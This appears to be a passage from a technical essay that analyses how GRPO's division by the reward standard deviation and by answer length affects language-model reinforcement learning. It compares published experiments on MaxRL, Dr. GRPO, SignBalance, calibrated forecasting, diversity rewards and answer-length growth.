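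For a setting with practically unlimited data, they trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. The opposite setting was a small, fixed dataset, for which they trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes, and MaxRL overtook them after about thirty. The maze results in this table come from a separate run with smaller batches:

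| Task | Method | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | RLOO | 27.5% | 48.5% (k = 1,024) |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2% | 83.4% |
| Maze | GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% (k = 256) |
| Maze | MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% |

On GSM8K, MaxRL scored about 4 points higher than GRPO with a single attempt and almost 35 points higher with 1,024 attempts. GRPO and RLOO differed by less than 2 points on both measures, so in this test, whether to divide by the standard deviation mattered much less than switching to log p.

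In the largest runs, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. They compared MaxRL mainly with GRPO and report no RLOO run at this scale. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks and improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained base model in seven of eight cases. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the 4-billion-parameter base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 at least once in 4,096 attempts, while the MaxRL model solved 27.

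The paper's reported gain of "up to 20×" in test-time efficiency comes from these runs. It compares how many answers each trained model must produce to have the same chance of including a correct one, assuming a perfect checker then picks it out. On the four main benchmarks, the GRPO model needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many answers as the MaxRL model. The figure does not measure the computation used in training or accuracy on a single attempt. MaxRL's answers were also generally longer, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in number of answers.

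MaxRL's lead over GRPO shrinks without a checker to identify correct answers. When each model's final answer was the most common of several thousand, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model beat the GRPO model by 1.5 to 7 percentage points on five benchmarks. On the two AIME sets, the gain was one problem out of 30.

One weakness in these comparisons is that the researchers list a single learning rate per task for all methods, except in the image test, where they tried rates from 0.001 to 1. MaxRL also produced larger gradients in the Qwen runs. An optimizer such as Adam removes most of a constant difference in gradient scale, but tuning the learning rate separately for each method would have made the comparison cleaner.

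### Does every objective lead to the same model?

Liu and colleagues argue that the divisor does not belong in the update, because the gradient of the mean reward contains none. This is correct if the goal is to maximize mean reward on the training prompts, but that mean depends on which problems are in the training set. Doubling a prompt's weight has the same average effect as including it twice, and removing easy problems before training sets their weight to zero. Equal weights keep the training set's mix of problems, which a team may have good reasons to change.

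Davis and Recht think the choice of objective matters less than the debate implies. A model expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly with certainty can maximize every increasing function of the success rates at once. They compare this to two standard losses for classifiers, the hinge loss and the logistic loss, which lead to the same dividing line when a line can separate the classes perfectly. They see no reason to prefer any transform to plain p, though they allow that the choice may affect the course of training and that the best one will depend on the context.

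The argument depends on the model being able to solve everything. Suppose instead that a small model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart, and each kind needs its own method. The model uses method A with probability q and method B otherwise, so its success rates on the two kinds are q and 1 − q. If 60% of the training problems need method A, the mean success rate is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, where the model solves every problem that needs method A and none of the others. The log objective, 0.6·log q + 0.4·log(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.6. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.6 lowers the mean success rate from 60% to 52%, but raises the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 60% to 99%.

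GRPO's objective gives the same result here as the plain success rate. Its weight is the same at q and 1 − q, so the nearly solved problems receive the same extra weight as the failing ones, and the larger group still determines the result. The log-odds objective behaves the same way. When prompts compete this directly, only a divisor that treats hard and easy prompts differently can protect the hard ones.

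The GSM8K results are consistent with this. GRPO and RLOO pushed the success rates of most training problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over the whole range.

When training time is limited, the choice of divisor matters even if prompts do not compete. In the one-parameter logistic model, with large groups and learning rates matched at p = 0.5, dividing by the standard deviation raises a prompt's success rate from 5% to 50% in about 66% of the time needed without a divisor. Dividing by the variance takes about 47% of that time, and dividing by the mean about 31%. Davis and Recht's argument implies that all four versions would eventually reach a success rate near 1, but a run that stops after 1,000 steps may leave many prompts far from it.

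### Stabilized variance and local curvature

Bay and Yearick call the division a modelling choice that gives up some alignment with raw accuracy for a "variance-stabilized objective". The arcsine transform makes the noise in an estimated success rate nearly independent of p, but making noise equal across prompts doesn't make it smaller. Without the division, the mean squared advantage in a group is σ², which for large groups is 0.0475 at p = 0.05 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. If the gradients of single answers are about equally long, the prompt at p = 0.05 adds about a fifth as much squared noise to the batch as the prompt at p = 0.5. The division raises the mean square to 1 in every mixed group. It amplifies the noise most for the prompts whose signal is weakest relative to their noise, so variance stabilization gives little reason to expect steadier training.

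*Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, which Bay and Yearick cite as the local-curvature account, defends the divisor as a way to choose step sizes. In gradient ascent, the safe step size is inversely proportional to the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). When p is near 0 or 1, the curvature is therefore small and a larger step is safe.

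At a single point, this bound would suggest dividing by the variance, but the curvature can rise as the parameters move. Over a neighbourhood large enough to contain the whole GRPO step, the bound is proportional to the standard deviation, which gives GRPO's divisor.

The main theorem bounds how slowly the gradient of the success rate can shrink during training. GRPO's bound is REINFORCE's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the within-prompt standard deviation, averaged over all prompts and steps, so GRPO has the better guarantee if that average is below 0.4. A prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. If all prompts stayed at a 50% success rate, the factor would be 1.25 and REINFORCE would have the better guarantee.

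The theorem supports less than the paper's title claims. If every prompt has a success rate of 5%, the factor is 0.54, which favours GRPO. But dividing every update by the same number is then equivalent to raising the learning rate, so part of the proven gain must come from the conservative step size that the theorem assigns to REINFORCE. The proof also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so progress on one prompt never affects another. This rules out the competition between prompts that would let difficulty weights change the final result. Other assumptions are exact gradients, a single correct answer per prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model.

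The theorem also measures progress by the plain success rate, so it supports the division as a faster way to maximize the objective Liu and colleagues want, but not the arcsine objective itself. The same paper proposes a variant, IS-GRPO, that samples prompts in proportion to their current standard deviation. Dividing each update by that standard deviation, as GRPO does, then cancels the sampling weight on average, so the expected update follows the gradient of mean reward. A trainer can therefore adapt the step size to each prompt without reweighting the objective. In the paper's training runs, per-prompt division beat both no division and a shared divisor at 1.5 billion parameters, but the differences disappeared at 7 billion.

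### Hard prompts and nearly solved prompts

The remaining defence is that hard prompts need the extra weight, which Bay and Yearick say can help rescue them. The plain gradient is small near p = 0, so a prompt that the model rarely solves improves slowly and may still be unsolved when training ends. Such a prompt also has a lot of room to improve, since a success rate of 5% can rise by 95 points. But if the aim is to help hard prompts, dividing by the standard deviation is much less effective than dividing by the group mean.

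The argument does not apply to nearly solved prompts. A prompt the model solves 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 percentage points, yet for large groups GRPO weights each of those points 2.3 times as heavily as a point gained at 50%. Users who can check several answers would barely notice the improvement, since eight attempts at such a prompt almost always include a correct one already.

Giving extra weight to prompts with high success rates makes more sense where reliability matters. If a task needs twenty consecutive steps, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 82%. In the one-parameter model, with the same matching of learning rates, GRPO makes this per-step improvement almost four times as fast as plain training, while MaxRL takes twice as long as plain training. But this supports GRPO's weighting only when the trainer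 rewards each step as a separate prompt. If the reward depends on the whole task, p is the chance of finishing, and a task at 36% counts as moderately hard.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the rise in GRPO's weight near p = 1 contributes to the loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy prompts. This rise cannot be the only cause, because RLOO has flat weights and did as badly as GRPO at pass@1,024 on GSM8K.

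A more direct comparison uses the objective √p, whose weight is 1/(2√p). For hard prompts this weight is proportional to GRPO's, but it keeps falling as p approaches 1. In the ImageNet test, the √p objective did better than GRPO and worse than MaxRL. We would expect this order if weight on nearly solved examples is wasted and hard examples need more weight than GRPO gives them, though the test used an image classifier trained from scratch.

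## When the standard deviation magnifies small, noisy or lucky differences in reward

With 0/1 rewards, σ in a mixed group of eight is never below about 0.33, so dividing by it at most roughly triples an advantage. But many tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, have no single right answer for a program to check, so trainers often use a second language model to score each answer on a continuous scale. The scores in a group can then differ by only a hundredth of a point, and only ε limits how much the division magnifies that difference.

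### Graded scores

Suppose one group of three answers has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Their standard deviations are 0.408 and 0.041. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The division removes the scale of the rewards, so a gap of 0.05 affects training as much as a gap of 0.5.

As with 0/1 rewards, the constant ε helps only if it is comparable in size to σ. The table gives the advantage of the best answer in each group:

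| Rewards | No division | Division, ε = 0.0001 | Division, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.4999, 0.5, 0.5001 | 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.001 |

An ε of 0.1 restores part of the distinction between the first two groups, but a suitable value depends on the spread of the scores, which can change during training.

Noisy scores make the problem worse. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but a judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.02. An exact scorer would give all eight the same score, so the group would produce no reward gradient. With the noisy judge, dividing by the standard deviation scales up the errors until the mean squared advantage is 1, the same as in a group with real differences. Without the division, a group with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have a mean squared advantage 225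 times that of the noise-only group.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their reward averages up to three scores between 0 and 1. One language-model judge marks the answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and another rates its overall quality. Where the prompt sets explicit requirements, such as a word limit, small programs check them and provide the third score. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored the same 16 answers ten times. With the two judged scores alone, an answer's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time. Adding the programs reduced this to 11.8%. In a nearly tied group, dividing by σ makes these unreliable advantages as large as those in groups with clear differences, though it cannot change their sign.

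Weng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without the division, using a method related to GRPO that computes one probability ratio per answer instead of one per token. In the run without the division, they multiplied the mean-centred rewards by 6, which is equivalent to using a σ of 1/6 for every group. The two runs started out alike, but the run without the division later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions.

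This is weak evidence on its own. The researchers call the comparison a diagnostic, show it only as smoothed curves and report no repeat runs. They also used a different judge than in their main experiments. The two versions may have differed in step size as well as in how they weighted prompts. According to Weng and colleagues, answers to the same prompt become more alike in overall quality during training. If the spread of rewards shrinks too, a fixed multiplier produces smaller advantages late in training, while the division keeps them about the same size. The run without the division may therefore have benefited from something like a falling learning rate, although the Adam optimizer offsets much of a slow change in gradient size.

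### Several rewards added together

Trainers often add several rewards together before normalizing the sum. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for using the required format. In two groups of eight, seven answers earn 0, while the best answer earns 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best answer an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 in both groups, so an answer that meets both criteria gets no larger an advantage than one that meets only one. Without the division, the best answer's advantage would be 0.875 in the first group and 1.75 in the second.

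Adding the rewards can also hide which one an answer earned, even without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is correct but badly formatted, six are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. The first seven all have a total reward of 1, so the correct answer gets the same advantage as the six wrong but well-formatted ones.

Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results recovers both distinctions:

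| Answer | Total reward | Advantage, add then normalize | Advantage, normalize then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted (1) | 1 | +0.38 | +0.91 |
| Wrong, well formatted (6) | 1 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, badly formatted (1) | 0 | −2.65 | −2.11 |

But normalizing each reward separately magnifies small differences in each one. If judged quality varies by 0.02 within a group and the share of requirements met varies by 0.3, both end up with a standard deviation of 1 and count equally. Noise in the first score can then cancel a real difference in the second. A trainer could instead keep the rewards on their original scales and give correctness a larger weight in the sum, which also breaks the tie.

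### Answers that are right by luck

A reward can also be exact and still misleading, because a checker that sees only the final answer cannot tell reasoning from guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO magnifies the effect of lucky guesses. They split the success rate into two parts. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability r, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, then

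$$p=r+(1-r)\,g$$

On a multiple-choice question with four options, the chance g of guessing correctly is about 1/4. If the model finds the answer by reasoning 10% of the time (r = 10%) and guesses otherwise, its success rate is 32.5%, and reasoning accounts for 31% of the correct answers. A lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the model worked it out or guessed it. Wang and colleagues call the part due to guessing the "spurious advantage".

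Dividing by the standard deviation makes this problem worse but doesn't cause it. Without the division, the lone correct answer in a group of 16 would still get an advantage of 0.94, nearly twice the 0.5 that a correct answer gets in an evenly split group. With the division, the ratio is 3.87. Lone correct answers are also uncommon when guessing is easy. A model that guesses at random among four options gets four of 16 right on average, and exactly one right in only about 5% of groups. When four are right, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 after the division.

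Guessing matters less when answers are free-form. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in the MATH training set by type and found that 56% belong to types with a limited range, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10. However, they count a range as limited if a random guess is right at least 0.5% of the time. Their figures imply that a random answer of the right type would be correct about 1.5% of the time across the whole set. They also say that picking at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but that is the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten. A random pick among them can score no higher than always answering "2", the best single guess, which scores 2.69%.

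Their proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer an advantage of +1. If k of the G answers are correct, each wrong answer gets −k/(G − k), so that the advantages add up to zero. A lone correct answer in 16 then gets +1 instead of +3.87, but a lone wrong answer gets −15 instead of −3.87. The claim that the size of an advantage no longer depends on the mix of answers in the group therefore holds only for correct answers. SignBalance is equivalent to dividing by the group's failure rate, 1 − k/G. In large groups its difficulty weight is 1/(1 − p), the mirror image of MaxRL's 1/p, so it strongly favours prompts the model has almost mastered.

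The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with groups of 16 and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average of eight | SAT-Math (multiple choice) | AQuA (multiple choice) | MATH-500 (free-form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 | 65.62 | 29.53 | 56.60 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 68.75 | 25.98 | 55.60 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 71.88 | 35.43 | 53.60 |

These results don't show that σ is the cause. Dr. GRPO removes it and matches GRPO on average. The training set also contains almost no multiple-choice problems, so GRPO had little chance to reward lucky guesses. Some other effect of SignBalance probably explains its gains on multiple-choice tests. The gains are also uncertain. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so SignBalance's 6-point lead over GRPO may be a difference of four questions. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average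 score on the test benchmarks, although they also show that SignBalance stayed ahead throughout training.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO shrank to one point, 43.78 against 42.80. Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, a task in which many series of searches can lead to the same correct answer. It averaged 37.8% over six benchmarks, against 36.0% for Search-R1, the system they based their set-up on. About 70% of that gain came from one benchmark.

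### Predicting events that are random

Dividing by the standard deviation does the clearest harm when the outcome itself is uncertain. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to estimate the probability that an event will happen. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the model's estimate is 80%, the reward is log 0.8 when the event happens and log 0.2 when it does not. On average, this reward is highest when the estimate equals the true probability, so it should produce calibrated forecasts.

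All answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and a group of two contains the forecasts 70% and 80%. The 80% forecast earns 0.134 more than the other if the event happens and 0.405 less if it does not. On average it earns 0.028 less, so training without dividing by σ correctly favours 70%. In a group of two, dividing by σ gives the higher-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between them. The 80% forecast then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4, and training moves towards it. The same happens with forecasts of 98% and 99%.

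Larger groups behave similarly when the forecasts lie close together. Let q be the true probability, c the typical forecast and δ the spread of the forecasts. If the event happens, the reward changes with the forecast at a rate of 1/c, so the standard deviation of the rewards is about δ/c. If the event does not happen, the rate is −1/(1 − c) and the standard deviation is about δ/(1 − c). The average pressure to raise the forecast is then

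$$\text{without the division: }\ \frac{q}{c}-\frac{1-q}{1-c}\qquad\qquad\text{with it: }\ \frac{q/c}{\delta/c}-\frac{(1-q)/(1-c)}{\delta/(1-c)}=\frac{2q-1}{\delta}$$

The first expression is zero when c equals q, so training settles on the true probability. The second has the same sign for every c, so it pushes every forecast up if the event is more likely than not, and down otherwise, until they reach the ends of the scale.

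Bereket and Leskovec use the same imbalance to explain the mechanism. When forecasts concentrate above 50%, the rewards vary more if the event fails to happen. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for being right. Their simulated advantages show the same pattern with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the forecast, because the rate at which the reward changes cancels, as shown above, whatever the scoring rule.

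Here, dividing by the standard deviation changes the best policy even when there is only one prompt, because groups with different outcomes have different standard deviations. The bias therefore goes beyond reweighting prompts. With 0/1 rewards, by contrast, GRPO and Dr. GRPO have the same best policy for any single prompt.

The first experiment used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own random probability of "yes". The model was a table of adjustable probabilities for 99 possible forecasts, from 1% to 99%. GRPO drove the model's forecasts to 1% for every category with a true probability below 50%, and to 99% for every category above 50%.

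The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B on real biology. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells. The researchers tested it on genes that they had held out of training. They measured overconfidence by expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies:

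| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division by σ | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%. GRPO loses almost no accuracy, as the formula predicts, because the sign of 2q − 1 preserves which side of 50% q is on, and nothing else about q. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem, but GRPO is worse at ranking events by likelihood. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, was 0.75 on the simulated questions, against 0.82 for the other methods, and 0.69 against 0.72 on the genes.

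The design isolates the effect of the divisor well. None of the gene runs used length normalization, and in the simulation the results barely changed when the researchers varied the clipping and the number of updates per batch. However, the gene results make GRPO look worse than it would in careful use. The researchers picked the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three methods and evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training, because they wanted to see where GRPO ends up. Stopping it earlier might have reduced the error, but would not have removed the pressure towards extreme forecasts.

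### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some trainers reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, to keep the model's output varied. With this diversity bonus, subtracting the group mean is itself harmful, because each answer affects the rewards of the others and so the baseline depends on the answer being scored. Ordinary rewards don't have this problem, since one answer doesn't affect the rewards of the others.

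Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive the consequence. Let own(y) be the average reward of an answer y, and ext(y) the average total reward of the other G − 1 answers when y is in the group. For mean-centred advantages without the division, the expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],\qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}$$

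The gradient of the group's mean reward has α = +1, so GRPO has the wrong sign on the second term and penalizes an answer for raising the rewards of the others. RLOO has the same α as GRPO. For ordinary rewards, ext(y) is constant and drops out.

In a group of two, a bonus for being different goes to both answers or to neither, so subtracting the mean removes it. GRPO keeps 1/3 of the bonus's proper weight in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, and the share stays below one half at any group size.

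Dividing by σ adds a second distortion. Gao and colleagues tested it with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that differ. The policy with the highest group reward picks the best option 53.7% of the time. The table shows how often GRPO picks it at its fixed point, the policy at which the expected update is zero:

| Group size | Without the division | With the division |
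|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% |

The shift is large for groups of four because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small difference in reward. At that stage, only the two best options remain in use. When one answer picks the best option and three pick the second-best, the best option earns 1.17 more. When three pick the best and one picks the second-best, the second-best earns 0.17 more. The division gives both leads the same weight, so the second-best option gains far more than its lead justifies. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on this task with the division, picked the best option 69.5% of the time in groups of four and 71.7% in groups of eight, close to the calculated values.

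In this example the division happens to move the policy towards the optimum, because the centring had pushed it too far the other way, but this is not a general benefit. The researchers also trained the model to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions, with a reward that penalizes giving the same answer as the rest of the group. With groups of four, the squared error on new questions was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it, a gap smaller than some differences between repeat runs. With groups of two, the model nearly always gave the majority answer, and the error was 0.491 without the division and 0.508 with it, far above the untrained model's 0.197.

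Correcting the baseline made a much larger difference. Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward and does not divide by σ. It reduced the error to 0.081 with groups of two and 0.074 with groups of four.

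## How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO also divides by the length of each answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. They also suspect that it caused part of the growth in answer length during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. The bias follows from simple algebra, but its contribution to the growth is harder to establish because answer length also changes for other reasons.

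### The penalty on each token

In the first update on fresh answers, GRPO multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by A/|y|, the answer's advantage divided by its length. The plain policy gradient would give the same update if the reward were A/|y|. Correct answers have positive advantages and wrong answers have negative ones, so this reward favours short correct answers and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

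If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, every token in the short answer gets a penalty of 0.01 and every token in the long one gets 0.001. If the two answers open with different first steps, the update discourages the short answer's opening ten times as strongly. For correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the update encourages the short answer's opening ten times as strongly.

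GRPO still penalizes both wrong answers. But the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so any probability the short one loses must go to other answers, which can include the long wrong one.

### Which way the average length moves

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly half the time, always in 300 tokens. Another quarter of its answers are wrong and 100 tokens long, and the last quarter are wrong and 1,000 tokens long. The mean length is 425 tokens and the advantages are +1 and −1. In an idealized update, each answer's probability changes by a percentage proportional to how far its training signal lies above or below the average signal. The table compares GRPO's signal, A/|y|, with one that divides every answer by the same 425 tokens. All figures are in thousandths:

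| Answer | Share | Signal, own length | Relative to average | Signal, common length | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 300 tokens | 50% | +3.3 | +4.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 25% | −10.0 | −8.9 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 25% | −1.0 | +0.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

With the common divisor, both wrong answers become less likely at the same rate, and the mean length falls. With GRPO's divisor, the long wrong answer still gets a negative signal, but one less negative than the average, so it becomes slightly more likely and the mean length rises.

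For any mix of answers to one prompt, the same idealized update changes the mean length in proportion to

$$\sigma\cdot\mathrm{mean}(|y|)\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[1/|y|\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[1/|y|\big]\Big)$$

Short answers dominate an average of 1/|y|. The mean length therefore grows if the wrong answers include enough very short ones, even when wrong answers are longer on average, as in the example. If every wrong answer is longer than every right one, the mean length falls, but the long wrong answers still become more likely relative to the shorter wrong ones.

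Right and wrong answers have the same total weight in every group that contains both, so a low success rate does not by itself favour longer answers. The spread of lengths among the right and the wrong answers matters more than how many there are of each. By contrast, *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set pushes towards longer answers because it produces more wrong ones.

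In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) expect the length bias to have little effect in a single GRPO step, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly cancel. They note that clipping can upset this balance once the trainer takes several steps on the same batch. If clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, the preference for short correct answers outweighs the opposing effect and the model's answers get shorter, whereas removing more right answers makes them longer.

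Training logs typically show the mean reward and mean length, so this effect would not be visible in them. The reward rises because the update favours correct answers, while the length can rise because wrong answers are getting longer. A reader who sees both curves rise could conclude that the model is learning to solve problems by thinking for longer.

### What happened with Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, reward and answer length rose together at first. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's grew more slowly. They then tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Wrong answers were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not drop.

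GRPO and Dr. GRPO were also compared on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with little mathematical ability, after extra pretraining on mathematics. GRPO again raised both accuracy and length, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run might have concluded that long reasoning also emerges in Llama models after enough mathematical pretraining.

The same paper reports high scores for Dr. GRPO, including 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model. That run has no GRPO counterpart, so its score isn't evidence about the effect of dividing by length.

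Even the paired runs cannot isolate the effect of the length division, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by σ. Removing σ reduces the weight of very hard prompts, where answers are often longest, so it could also affect length. Both changes also alter the size of the updates.

Liu and colleagues found the same length division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). In March 2025 all five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published objective does not. Some of this code was older than GRPO. They guess that the habit came from pretraining, where programmers pack text into blocks of a fixed size, so averaging over a block divides by a constant. Answers vary in length, so the same line of code divides by a different number for each answer. Several teams saw answers grow under PPO,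 but this doesn't rule out GRPO's formula as a cause of longer answers, because their PPO code contained the same division.

### Runs that change only the length division

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They kept the division by σ and changed only how the trainer averages the token losses. One version divides each answer's summed token loss by that answer's length. The other divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. They tracked the gap between the mean lengths of right and wrong answers as a fraction of the overall mean length. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, per-answer division left wrong answers much longer than right ones, and training was unstable. DRPO, which has a different objective but also divides per answer, showed the same pattern. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B,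 which already writes long chains of reasoning, both methods trained stably.

The researchers trace this difference to how much answers to the same prompt vary in length. Early in training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the distilled one. The idealized formula above supports this explanation. If lengths are log-normally distributed, the effect of dividing by length within right or wrong answers grows with the square of that percentage, so it is about six times as strong for the base model.

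Nohara and colleagues also tried GFPO, which is meant to shorten answers by training on only the shortest ones, in this case eight of every 16. On both models, answers grew longer than in a run without any length control. The researchers suspect that discarding long answers also removes the penalty on long wrong answers. GRPO's length division weakens the same penalty, so the result fits Liu and colleagues' account, although nobody has tested the explanation separately.

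Liu, Yin and colleagues found the opposite effect on total length. They worked with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each answer and clips whole answers at a time. Their variant, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division and leaves σ in place:

| Model | Mean length, with division | Mean length, without | AIME 2024, with | AIME 2024, without |
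|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division by length made answers at least 1.5 times as long. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which excluded more wrong answers than right ones in their set-up. Correct answers then dominated the update, and the division favours shorter answers when they are correct. The results are consistent with the algebra, but they contradict the common summary that GRPO's length division makes answers longer.

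Other settings can reverse the trend even when the method still divides by length. In the same paper, a vision-language model's answers grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO, although both methods divide by length. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data, GSPO's answers grew too. Nohara and colleagues saw answers shrink when they made many updates on each large batch and grow when they made one update per batch. They blame a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed by the program that generates answers and those computed by the program that trains the model.

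Dividing by length may have little effect on accuracy in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps, using several variants of GRPO, one of which replaced only the length division with a constant. Average accuracy over two seeds ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across four variants, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so these runs could have missed a small effect. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same accuracy trends after switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO.

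### Harder problems and useful reasoning

The simplest alternative explanation for growing answer length is that longer reasoning improves accuracy. If long answers to a prompt are correct more often than short ones, the plain policy gradient lengthens answers even without dividing by length.

Nohara and colleagues' runs with various length penalties partly support this. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their four mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as average answer length increased across the trained models. On AIME 2024, however, a model whose answers averaged about 6,600 tokens scored 24.7%, while one trained without a length penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. In most of their tests, the extra length still made the model's most common answer correct on more problems, but individual answers varied more widely around it, and a better most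 common answer does not help training that rewards answers individually.

Problem difficulty, which Liu and colleagues suspect causes both long answers and errors, cannot explain the whole gap in length between wrong and right answers. In *Re²* (2026), researchers sampled 128 answers to each problem and found that, among answers to the same problem, longer ones were less often correct. They think a bad start leads the model into a long attempt from which it rarely recovers, in which case the error causes the length.

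Wrong answers can also be longer than right ones without GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) measured this gap on MATH-500 for several models. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong.

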